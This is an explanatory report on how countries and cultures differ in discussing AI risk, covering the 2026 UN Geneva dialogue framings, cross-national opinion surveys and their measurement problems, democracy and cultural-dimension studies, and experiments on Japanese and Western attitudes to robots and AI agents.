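# How countries and cultures differ in their discussion of AI risk

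## What is compared, and what could explain the differences

People and governments in most parts of the world now discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), but they do not all have the same dangers in mind. Four very different descriptions of AI circulated in the weeks around the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that scientists cannot rule out catastrophic harm from increasingly capable systems, whether acting on their own or used maliciously. The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries, said in a joint statement with China that AI was "first and foremost, a development issue". It saw AI as a way to improve schools, clinics and harvests,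 provided that poorer countries get the infrastructure, money and skills. A month earlier, President Donald Trump had promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries argued that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", as Lean reported in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026). They said their communities supply minerals, land, water and devalued labour but have no say in the outcome.

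All four could be right at once. They differ over which danger or promise comes first, and countries vary more in this ordering than in their overall level of fear.

### The kinds of AI risk

AI risk, in the broad sense, is any harm that people attribute to AI. Seven kinds come up most often:

- Misuse: someone uses AI to do harm, for instance to run a fraud or to fabricate a sexual image of a real person.
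- Accidents: a system fails at its task, as when face recognition software picks out the wrong woman and the police arrest her.
- Loss of control: AI systems act against human intentions, and people can no longer correct or stop them.
- Unemployment: employers replace workers with AI.
- Violation of rights: a state or a company uses AI to watch, score, censor or discriminate against people.
- Exploitation: AI firms take labour, data, minerals or water from people who get little in return.
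- Dependence on foreign firms: a country relies on AI that it can neither build nor replace, so that a supplier abroad can change the terms or cut it off.

The categories overlap (the wrongful arrest is both an accident and a violation of rights), and other lists divide AI risks differently. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier classifications, has seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harms, and failures of AI systems. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, opened its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) with the danger of depending on a foreign supplier, which has no domain of its own in the MIT list. A researcher using that list to sort documents would presumably file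 this worry under socioeconomic harms, with inequality and pollution, and would then have trouble separating it from them.

Rich countries can fear dependence too. In his memorandum, Trump complained of "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and ordered officials to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system American forces rely on.

Two countries can be equally worried about AI but worried about different things. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the harms in news articles from six countries into the MIT domains. Malicious use came up in similar shares of the Indian and Israeli articles (34.5 and 34.9 per cent), but discrimination and toxic content came up in 15.5 per cent of the Indian articles and 25.9 per cent of the Israeli ones. A single score for "concern about AI" would hide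 this difference.

### Who is speaking, and in what terms

Public discourse is what ordinary people say in surveys, online and in protest. Elite discourse is what officials, experts, executives and leading media say. A national AI strategy often doesn't reflect what the nation fears. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Similarly, in a survey experiment in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that highly educated, well-paid professionals and managers favored safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did. The study defines elites by social class rather than public office, so the result only suggests why ministers and citizens might disagree.

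A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. For example, UN News previewed the Geneva meeting under a headline about "catastrophic harm", while China's state news agency, in Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), reported the outcome as a call for inclusion and wider access. The Chinese report does mention danger, quoting the president of the UN General Assembly on deepfakes (AI-fabricated images or recordings of real people) that target women and girls, but it doesn't mention loss of control. This comparison supports only limited conclusions, because a preview with interviews differs from a short wire story anyway, and UN News also included Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, on developing countries' fear that the AI divide will leave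 them behind. Scholars call a frame a sociotechnical imaginary when it grows into a widely shared picture of a desirable future, backed by institutions.

The term "Global South", used for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, needs care. It has little to do with latitude and suggests more unity than these countries have. China, for example, negotiates beside the Group of 77, yet Tammsaar counted it with the United States as one of the two countries where the leading AI developers are based. Naming the country is nearly always more informative.

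"AI sovereignty" means the ability of a state or a people to build, run and govern AI without depending on foreign firms or governments. Almost everyone supports it, partly because the term is used loosely. The South Centre, which is concerned with freedom from foreign suppliers, wants states to treat training data as a sovereign resource and to use open-source AI so that no single supplier can lock them in. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, urged governments at a summit in New Delhi to adopt "real AI sovereignty" built on American technology, as New India Abroad reported in *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). The South Centre would probably call that dependence. Kratsios meant freedom from international rules, and he also said at the summit that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's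 *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

### Why an average is not a culture, and silence is not consent

If people in one country rate AI more favourably than people in another, saying that the first country has a more AI-friendly culture restates the difference without explaining it. A national average combines people of different ages, incomes and religious beliefs, and it usually leaves out everyone who has never heard of AI.

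Direct evidence also counts against inferring opinions about AI from values. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) sorted World Values Survey respondents from 24 countries into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. Differences between the groups accounted for 0.70 per cent of the variation in whether people judged AI good or bad for humanity. The groups cut across borders, so the figure does not measure how far countries differ, and the data include neither mainland China nor India. Still, if people with similar values disagree about AI almost as much as respondents in general do, one cannot infer a nation's view of AI from its values.

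A lack of public criticism is also hard to interpret. Critics of AI are much less visible in China than in the United States, and Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, attributes the quiet to "control, not consent". Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, criticised face recognition in the city's subway and later a proposed national online identity system. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, so a later count of critical posts would have been lower. Wang's cases show that the quiet is poor evidence of approval, but not that a suppressed majority opposes AI, because under censorship an outside observer can't tell indifference or enthusiasm from caution. People may also say nothing because no journalist asked them, no organisation took up their complaint, or they had more pressing troubles.

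### Three rival explanations

Many writers explain the differences by cultural values. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) traces Japan's favourable view of AI mainly to the place of robots in everyday life and to a culture that prizes harmony. Matching an attitude to a plausible tradition does not test the explanation, because if the Japanese had been fearful, a writer could have cited some other Japanese tradition. A more rigorous approach uses cultural dimensions, which are country scores on value scales such as individualism or uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with unclear situations). The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) lists uncertainty avoidance among the influences on attitudes to AI. This approach makes testable predictions. Attitudes should follow the scores even among countries with similar incomes and similar freedom of speech,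 and societies with a common heritage but different regimes, such as Taiwan and mainland China, should have similar attitudes. Attitudes should also change slowly, and no single scandal should shift them much.

If political control of speech explains the differences, people should voice more worry when they are anonymous than when they sign their names. Public debate should also leave out only certain topics. Wang describes this pattern in China, where people can discuss job losses and scams but face reprisals for criticizing state surveillance. Debate should also open or close abruptly when the rules change. Political control doesn't explain why Germans and Brazilians differ. It may also shape what people believe as well as what they dare to say, in which case even a perfectly anonymous survey would find no hidden worry.

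Countries may discuss AI risk differently because they stand to gain or lose different things from AI economically. If so, governments and citizens in poorer, fast-growing economies would emphasise growth and access. Countries that supply labour and minerals would talk about exploitation, countries that buy their AI abroad would talk about dependence, and countries that own the industry would resist international rules. Attitudes would also change as a country's economic position changed, regardless of its traditions.

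Lundgren and Tallberg offer some support. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals with varying features. The preference for safety over innovation was weakest in China and India, and in China it was not statistically significant. Indian politics and media are far more competitive than China's, so censorship cannot easily account for both results. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest an appetite for growth as a plausible explanation. Respondents in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones, while the Chinese preferred national rules and the Americans had no clear preference. China and the United States have little in common in culture or regime, but together they have most of the AI industry.

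But Americans were also among the strongest supporters of safety, so having the AI industry does not make a public relaxed about it. The explanation has to include national income as well, and two factors can fit data from only seven countries rather easily.

A single finding often fits all three explanations. In *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025), Chinese participants rated AI-powered traffic surveillance as less risky and more acceptable than Europeans and Americans did. That could reflect deference to authority, caution in answering, or confidence in a technology that promises growth. The regions' ratings of conventional traffic surveillance did not differ, which slightly weakens the first two explanations. A general deference to authority, or a general fear of criticising the police, should have affected those ratings too. China is a hard case because all three explanations predict the same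 result. Countries where they predict different results are more useful as evidence, even when their debates are less prominent.

### What the evidence can show

Surveys ask people in many countries the same question, but they seldom reveal the reasons for the answers, and translation can change the question. Experiments vary one feature at a time and so can identify a cause, but usually for only a handful of countries. Text analysis measures what governments and newspapers publish, which may not be what readers think. Allaham and colleagues used only English-language outlets, so their figures for India leave out the Hindi press, and they could retrieve only 17.5 per cent of the articles they had selected. The record of a single country (its laws, protests, court cases and deleted posts) shows the order of events and often the mechanism, but it offers no controlled comparison. Tests of AI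 models show whose values the models' answers reflect, which is evidence about training data and company choices and only indirectly about any population. Diplomatic records show what governments were willing to endorse. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), the Geneva statement that Uruguay delivered for the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, whereas Uruguay's own statement called for AI grounded in international human rights law.

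Six events recur in these debates:

- March 2016: match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, Seoul
- July 2017: China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan
- August 2024: entry into force of the European Union's AI Act
- February 2026: India AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- 6–7 July 2026: UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva
- 17–20 July 2026: World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), Shanghai

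## Surveys across countries and what predicts their results

### The pattern in the newest surveys

*Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), the fifth yearly survey on the subject by the market research company Ipsos, covered 32 countries. Its main geographical finding was that people in Asia and Latin America are, on average, more likely to think that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous about it. Across all the countries, the average shares of excited and nervous people were almost equal, and many respondents were both. Overall, 49 per cent thought that the benefits of AI outweigh its harm to the environment and 39 per cent disagreed. Disagreement on this question was also regional, and was more common in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

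These opinions have changed little in Ipsos surveys since a sudden shift between the 2022 and 2023 editions, after the release of ChatGPT. In India, however, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest increase of any country surveyed, while excitement rose by only two, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of AI statistics. The 2025 survey had about 770 respondents per country on average, so chance alone would rarely move a national figure by more than five or six points. A cultural trait that changes over generations can hardly have caused such a large increase within a year.

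The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers from 25 countries. In the median country, 34 per cent were mainly concerned, 16 per cent mainly excited, and 42 per cent equally both. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, as were 48 per cent of Brazilians, but only 19 per cent of Indians and 16 per cent of South Koreans were. Brazil was therefore close to the United States and far from the regional pattern, and South Korea, a rich democracy, was at the opposite end from Italy.

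The figures for South Korea and India are low for different reasons. In South Korea nearly everyone answered, and 61 per cent chose "equally". In India about a quarter of respondents chose none of the three answers, and just 14 per cent had heard or read a lot about AI. Across the 25 countries, awareness of AI correlated strongly with GDP per person (0.81).

Americans have continued to grow more concerned about AI. In June 2026, 52 per cent were mainly concerned, up from 37 per cent in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI*. Young adults have become as concerned as older ones. According to Pew's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans under 30 now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61 per cent in 2024.

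The widest of these surveys, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Its report, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), found that 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39 per cent in advanced economies. Other researchers call this gap the emerging-economy premium. It was strongest in China, India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. However, people gave similar answers across countries when asked about particular dangers, such as job loss, misinformation or loss of privacy. The gap therefore has more to do with how much good people expect from AI than with how much harm they expect.

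Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people in emerging economies are more willing to rely on AI because they have more to gain from it, relative to what they have now. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, on the 2025 survey, likewise linked excitement about AI to people's economic outlook. Norway, Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and Latvia go against the pattern, since they are advanced economies with comparatively high trust.

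Countries differ even more in whether people trust their own government to regulate AI. Stanford HAI reports that 81 per cent of people do in Singapore, 76 per cent in Indonesia and 31 per cent in the United States, with a global average of 54 per cent. These answers probably reflect confidence in the government as much as views of AI. When Pew asked Americans a similar question two months after a Republican president took office, 54 per cent of Republicans and people who lean Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic.

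### Why the numbers are hard to compare

In September 2026, Pew and Gallup published surveys of 37 countries within five days of each other. Pew found that more people expect AI to destroy jobs than to create growth (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). These findings can both be true, since a person may expect AI to eliminate jobs and still be optimistic about it overall. The surveys agree about where people worry, with Pew finding concern especially widespread in high-income countries and Gallup in Western ones. Country rankings are generally more reliable than the exact figures.

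Small differences in wording can change survey results considerably. The American figure of 31 per cent for trust in the government comes from Ipsos, which asked about regulating AI "responsibly". Pew asked whether the country would regulate it "effectively", counted "some trust" as trust, and got 44 per cent. Both organisations interviewed Americans in late March 2025, so events cannot explain the 13-point gap. The United States came last in the Ipsos survey, which did not include Greece. Greece came last in Pew's, with 22 per cent.

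Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose. The Melbourne team asked whether the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and included an option to say the two are balanced. In advanced economies, 38 per cent chose benefits, 37 per cent risks and 25 per cent balance. Ipsos asks people whether they agree or disagree that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. If those who chose balance had to answer that question, the share favouring benefits could be anywhere from 38 to 63 per cent, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

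Agree-or-disagree questions are also prone to agreement bias, because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear. This bias is stronger in some countries than in others, and it can make a population look both more excited and more nervous than it is. Comparing answers to opposite statements is one way to check for it. In the 2025 data, China and Indonesia were the most excited countries, yet fewer than half of their respondents were nervous. Agreement bias would have raised both numbers, so it cannot be the main reason for their enthusiasm.

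Survey results may also depend on who answers. Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and several other countries, and by telephone in most of Europe. The Melbourne survey ran entirely online. Stanford HAI warns that online panels in emerging economies, such as Nigeria, can contain too many young, urban and educated people. Gillespie's team found that the differences between economies held after they controlled for age and education. These controls reduce the problem, but a graduate in Lagos who joins an online panel may still be keener on technology than one who doesn't.

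The figures for China show several of these problems together. In the Melbourne survey, over 80 per cent of the Chinese employees questioned regularly used AI at work. In the Ipsos data, 78 per cent of the Chinese adults questioned expected AI to reduce the time they need to get things done. These are separate findings about different groups, and neither measures how many Chinese people trust AI. The Melbourne figure is also a doubtful estimate for the Chinese workforce, because India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also scored above 80 per cent, whereas in data on whole populations AI use rises with national income. The Chinese results from Ipsos are harder to check than the rest because, as Stanford HAI notes, they may not appear in the company's published reports.

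Translation can also make countries' results differ. The World Values Survey, an academic survey that has compared values across countries since the 1980s, asks whether AI is good or bad for humanity and lets people answer that they have not heard of it. In the latest round, about 12 per cent of respondents gave that answer, but nobody in Morocco or Singapore did. Flanders and Nungsari suspect that the questionnaires or translations differed, since it is unlikely that every Moroccan in the sample had heard of AI. The estimated share of people in a country who have an opinion can also change by as much as 32 points depending on how researchers treat "don't know" answers.

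### Hofstede's dimensions and what they predict

Most researchers who test culture as an explanation take their cultural dimensions from Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist who began by comparing the answers of IBM employees in dozens of countries around 1970. He eventually scored countries on six dimensions, mostly on scales of about 0 to 100. Studies of AI have mainly used uncertainty avoidance and two others:

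- Individualism: how far people see themselves as independent persons instead of members of a group to which they owe loyalty.
- Power distance: how far the less powerful accept that power is unequally distributed.

The framework predicts that people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance will be wary of a new technology. It predicts that people in individualist countries will try it early and like it, as will people in countries with low power distance, where they are less likely to wait for permission. In *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025) started from these expectations. They based the one about individualism partly on an American survey in which individualists thought better of AI, though Hofstede insisted that his scores describe countries, not individual people.

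### Democracy and acceptance of AI in 47 countries

In *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) asked whether political systems could explain the higher acceptance of AI in emerging economies. They compared national averages from the Melbourne survey with the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, which rates countries from 0 to 10 on elections, the functioning of government, participation, political culture and civil liberties. More democratic countries were less accepting of AI.

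The simplest version of their model is a straight line through 47 points:

acceptance = 4.071 − 0.133 × democracy score

The line gives an acceptance of 3.54 for a country with a score of 4 and 2.87 for one with a score of 9, a difference of about 0.67 points (5 × 0.133). That is a large difference, since average acceptance is only 0.51 points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones (3.42 against 2.91).

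But democracies also tend to be richer and older. Kiss and Rosa-García therefore added controls for GDP per person, average age, the share of women and levels of education, and for three measures of AI literacy: knowledge, confidence in using AI, and training. The coefficient for acceptance shrank to −0.046, which makes the difference between the same two countries 0.23 points. They did the same for how trustworthy people think AI is and for how far they are willing to trust it:

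| Effect of five more points of democracy on | With no controls | With all controls |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of AI | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Perceived trustworthiness of AI | −0.87 | −0.34 |
| Trust in AI | −0.90 | −0.22 (not statistically significant) |

Without the democracy score in the model, emerging economies score 0.514 points higher on acceptance. Adding it reduces this premium to 0.335. Across the paper's three measures, democracy accounts for an estimated 35 to 40 per cent of the premium. That share depends on which countries count as emerging. If Hungary, Poland and Romania move to the advanced group, the reduction for acceptance is only about 29 per cent. Adding emerging status to the model also cuts the democracy coefficient from −0.133 to −0.071, so one could equally say that economic position accounts for nearly half of the effect of democracy. "Accounts for" here refers only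 to statistical overlap, which does not show which of the two factors matters.

Still, the result held with two other democracy indices. It also held with democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom, so AI's effects on politics cannot have produced it. Leaving out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt made the relationship steeper, at −0.168 without controls. Censorship may be a reason for Chinese optimism, but the pattern also holds among the other 43 countries.

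Kiss and Rosa-García suggest three reasons why democracy might make people more sceptical of AI. People in less democratic countries may get used to opaque official decisions and stop asking a machine for reasons. They may have learned to defer to authority. Or they may defend the institutions they live under and extend this tolerance to "black-box" systems. Two other explanations would produce the same pattern. A free press may report more of AI's failures, or people in authoritarian states may answer surveys more cautiously.

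The small number of countries is the hardest limitation to overcome. The full model has eleven predictors for 47 countries, or about four countries per predictor. With so little data, a model can fit very well (this one accounts for 92 per cent of the variation in acceptance) and still give the predictors the wrong weights, especially when wealth, age, schooling and democracy rise and fall together. Surveying another 48,340 people in the same countries would make the averages more precise but would not add any countries. The literacy controls are another source of doubt because they rely on self-reports. People who like AI may also claim to be good at using it, in which case controlling for literacy removes part of the attitude that the model should explain.

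### Values and opinions of individuals in 24 countries

A study of individuals avoids this shortage. Flanders and Nungsari used 40,960 World Values Survey respondents, of whom 33,803 judged AI good or bad for humanity. They trained a prediction model on 287 survey questions unrelated to AI, then examined which answers the model relied on.

Optimism about science was by far the strongest predictor of opinions about AI. People who thought that science and technology make the world better were more likely to think AI is good for humanity, and this question ranked among the ten best predictors at least once in every country. University education, frequent use of email, openness to immigration and a preference for letting experts decide also predicted a favourable opinion. Individual opinions are still hard to predict. Given one person who thinks AI is good and one who thinks it is bad, the model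 correctly identifies which is which 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without the science question, it is right 75 per cent of the time, because other answers contain much of the same information.

This result is close to circular, because people who like technology can be expected to like a particular technology. The paper argues that AI raises worries of its own, about surveillance, jobs and machines making decisions, which a believer in science might share. The link's varying strength supports this. Among secular, cosmopolitan respondents, a standard step up in optimism about science went with a rise of nearly 17 percentage points in favourable opinion of AI, compared with only about 5 among well-connected religious traditionalists.

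The eleven value profiles explained little of the variation between individuals, and their averages differed by only 13 points. Favourability did not rise or fall steadily from traditional to modern groups. The most favourable group, at 62 per cent, was secular, liberal about sex and family, and distrustful of institutions. Three religious groups followed at 60 to 61 per cent. The most cosmopolitan liberals averaged 54 per cent, and the least favourable group, at 49 per cent, was religious and socially conservative.

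Flanders and Nungsari also sorted the 24 countries into three groups by their values. Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco had the highest average, with 66 per cent of those who gave an opinion calling AI good. The average was 61 per cent in a mostly rich and secular group that includes Japan, Sweden and the United States, and 57 per cent in the remaining ten countries, which include Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru and South Africa. That last figure is hard to reconcile with the emerging-economy premium, because those ten should have been above the rich countries if poorer countries were generally keener on AI.

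Pew's figures are consistent with this. Only 20 per cent of Nigerians, 17 per cent of Kenyans and 16 per cent of Indians were mainly excited about AI, against 22 per cent of Swedes and South Koreans. The Melbourne survey's online panel probably exaggerates how much more enthusiastic people in poorer countries are. The evidence that they are less concerned is stronger, though some of the people with low concern have scarcely heard of AI.

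### Tweets about ChatGPT from 117 countries

Rauchfleisch and colleagues studied unprompted opinions by collecting 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT that 1.6 million users posted in the two months after its launch on 30 November 2022. A language model classified the tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and its labels matched a human coder's on 87 per cent of a test sample. The model also inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles. Half of the tweets were neutral and 31 per cent were positive.

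Few of the predictions from Hofstede's dimensions held. Users in individualist countries joined the discussion earlier, as expected, but they were more negative, the opposite of what the American survey had suggested. By the study's coefficients, a 50-point increase in individualism raises the odds of a negative tweet rather than a neutral one by roughly a third and lowers the odds of a positive one by about a seventh. Countries with high uncertainty avoidance had slightly fewer positive tweets but not more negative ones, and their users did not join the discussion later. Power distance did not predict any of these outcomes.

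Attitudes also varied by occupation, with people in jobs that require mathematics more positive and people in jobs that require writing less positive. When a user announced on 10 December that he had published a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, writers, editors and art directors reacted angrily. Economic interest therefore divides people within a country, and a national average partly reflects the mix of occupations in the sample.

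Opinion also became more negative over the two months, mainly because sceptics joined late, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds, which most did not. In countries where many people are only now hearing about AI, nervousness in surveys could rise in the same way, without any individual becoming more nervous. It is unknown whether this contributed to the jump in India.

The paper acknowledges that tweets are a poor sample of a population. Twitter attracts professionals, and some governments restrict access to it. Two-thirds of the tweets were in English, and over a quarter of those with a known country came from the United States. Fewer than half of the users could be given Hofstede scores. In a sample checked against complete profiles, about 83 per cent of the inferred countries were correct. The paper argues that the bias is useful because the aim was to observe the people shaping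 the early debate. But its claims about "individualist cultures" apply only to Twitter users from those cultures in the winter of 2022–23.

### Why countries do not behave like individuals

These patterns across countries may not hold for the individuals within them. If individualist countries are more negative about ChatGPT, it does not follow that individualists dislike it, or that any dislike comes from fear for their autonomy. Inferring the motives of individuals from the averages of their groups is the ecological fallacy, and the AI surveys contain unusually clear examples of how this inference fails.

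In the Melbourne survey, people in richer countries trust AI less, but people with higher incomes trust it more, so inferring the link between a person's income and trust from country averages would get its direction wrong. Optimism about science shows a similar reversal. Individuals in the survey as a whole who are more optimistic about science tend to view AI more favourably, but Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco as a group were the least optimistic about science and the most favourable to AI. Rauchfleisch and colleagues found that individualist countries were more negative about AI, while the earlier American survey found that individualist people were more positive. These two findings are compatible because the first compares countries and the second compares individuals.

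The fallacy also affects the democracy study. Its data show that acceptance of AI is lower in democratic countries, but not that it is lower among people who firmly believe in democracy, or that supporters of authoritarian rule like AI because they are used to obeying. Testing those ideas would require measuring each person's political beliefs and opinion of AI, and comparing people within each country.

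The studies agree more about culture than they first seem to. Kiss and Rosa-García repeated their analysis with a newer index of individualism, available for 42 of their 47 countries. Individualist countries were less accepting of AI even after they controlled for the democracy score, which matches the findings from the tweets. But once they added wealth, age, education and AI literacy, the effect of individualism on acceptance disappeared, while the effect of democracy remained. Individualism still had a weak effect on perceived trustworthiness.

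Rauchfleisch and colleagues included occupational skills and three of Hofstede's dimensions in their models, but not national income or democracy. Individualist countries are mostly rich and democratic, so the apparent effect of individualism could instead reflect income or democracy. The one study that included all three variables covered only 42 countries, which limits how well it can separate their effects.

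Flanders and Nungsari differ from the other two on the more basic question of whether values matter much. Any large differences that remain between nations could come from newspapers, schools, governments or job markets as easily as from their inhabitants' values. Individualism might also work through these institutions. For example, a country with a long tradition of suing companies and protecting privacy may produce more critical news about AI, which even its least individualist citizens read. In that case culture would matter, but a survey of personal values would not detect its effect.

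## Experiments on robots and culture, and the case of Japan

The best-known cultural explanation of attitudes to AI is about robots. In its popular form, East Asians, and above all the Japanese, welcome robots because Shinto and Buddhism allow that objects as well as people may have spirits. Westerners, on this account, fear robots because Christianity reserved the soul for humans, which makes a thinking machine seem like an intruder. This explanation is much easier to test than most claims about culture. If it is right, the Japanese should like robots more than Westerners do and should hold more animist beliefs (beliefs that spirits inhabit animals, objects and natural forces), and those beliefs should explain why they like robots more.

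### How East and West might have come to differ

*Cultural Differences in People's Reactions and Applications of Robots* (Yam, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers three explanations for the difference: history, religion and exposure to robots.

According to the historical account, early societies in both regions were probably animist, and their traditions diverged over the last 3,000 years. Medieval Christians ranked everything in a "great chain of being", from rocks through plants, animals, humans and angels up to God. As religion lost influence, humans kept their special position in Western thought. A capable machine therefore threatens people's sense of being unique as well as their jobs.

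According to the religious account, Shinto preserves the older view in Japan. Shinto holds that *kami*, or divinity, lives in seas, mountains and flowers, and over 80 per cent of Japanese people take part in some Shinto practices. On this view, a robot can belong to the natural world like any other object.

The exposure account explains attitudes toward robots without relying on religion. Japanese children grow up with Doraemon, a robot cat who rescues a boy from his troubles, while American audiences watched *The Terminator*. People in Asia may also meet more robots in daily life, and familiarity often leads to liking. But it can also lead to disappointment, because people who deal with robots see them fail. Since the account can explain both affection and dislike, it is hard to refute unless researchers measure the quality of contact as well as the amount.

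Yam and colleagues acknowledge that most of these mechanisms are untested and that comparisons between East and West have given conflicting results. They add that most research on how people react to machines has sampled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies, although many of the machines are used elsewhere.

### A game in which people can exploit a machine

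People who fill in a questionnaire about robots may repeat what they think their country believes. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) instead reports an experiment in which people could earn money at a machine's expense. The 600 participants in Japan and 604 in the United States each played one round of one game, against either a human or an AI agent, for points that the researchers converted into cash.

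In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, and both players get 30 points. Or the first player can trust the second, who then chooses between 70 points each and a selfish outcome of 100 points for the second player and 0 for the first. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so taking the 100 points cannot be self-defence. Most second players in both countries shared with a human, but they treated AI differently:

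| Second players who chose 70 points each | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66% | 56% |
| United States | 75% | 34% |

At these rates, an AI agent that trusted a Japanese player would earn 39 points on average (0.56 × 70), more than the 30 it would be sure to get by stopping. With a player in the United States, it would earn an average of 24, so it would do better to stop.

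The other game was a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. Both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each can gain by defecting against a partner who cooperates. Among the Japanese, 41 per cent cooperated with humans and 42 per cent with AI, compared with 49 and 36 per cent of Americans. In this game, however, the difference between the two countries could have been due to chance.

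Afterwards the players rated their emotions from 0 to 6. Those who had exploited a cooperative AI agent reported an average guilt of 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, so Japanese players reported more guilt about exploiting an AI agent than Americans did about exploiting a human. Guilt may restrain Japanese players, but the researchers measured it only after the choice and found only a correlation.

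Before collecting the Japanese data, Karpus and colleagues publicly registered a prediction that people in Japan would also exploit AI more than humans, though perhaps less than Americans do. The data did not confirm this, and the paper describes such exploitation as absent in Japan. That conclusion is too strong, because Japanese second players did share less often with AI than with humans, and the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. The evidence is much stronger that the gap between how people treat humans and AI is smaller in Japan than in the United States, at least in the Trust game.

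The American results came from an earlier study, while the Japanese played between June and August 2021, so some of the difference could reflect the date or how each study recruited people. Both groups played before the release of ChatGPT. Karpus and colleagues suggest two possible explanations that don't involve spirits. The AI agent's points benefited nobody, but Japanese players may have been more likely to imagine a human who would gain from them. Or they may have cared more about their reputation, even in front of a machine.

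The result also does not clearly extend to the rest of East Asia. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which Chinese people considered it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver.

### Do animist beliefs explain the difference?

Most researchers who test the thesis measure anthropomorphism, which here means attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine. Anthropomorphism differs from animism, since someone can believe that a mountain has a spirit without thinking that it resembles a person.

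The second experiment in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2022) had 153 participants from Japan and South Korea and 160 from Germany and the United States. Participants said how far they could accept, for instance, that a spirit lives in the sea, and then judged scenes of a humanoid robot in everyday situations. The East Asian participants scored higher on animism, but the difference between the groups accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation in scores. A difference in animism this small can hardly produce a large difference in how East Asians and Westerners feel about robots.

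Westerners with stronger animist beliefs tended to place the robot closer to the human category, while East Asians with such beliefs tended to explain its behaviour by thoughts and wishes, without seeing it as more human. The question "does this robot have a mind?" may therefore mean different things to the two groups, which is a problem for any questionnaire that compares their answers.

The best evidence for anthropomorphism as an explanation comes from two studies of chatbots, with 1,659 people in total, by Dunigan Folk and colleagues at the University of British Columbia. Setionago (2025) summarised them in *East Asians more open to chatbot companionship than Westerners*. The first study was of 675 students at a Canadian university. Everyone expected to enjoy talking to a friend more than to a chatbot, but the gap was much smaller among students of East Asian heritage than among those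 of European heritage. East Asian students born in Canada looked forward to the chatbot less than those born abroad, so the attitude seems to depend on where people grow up. The two heritage groups did not differ significantly in animism.

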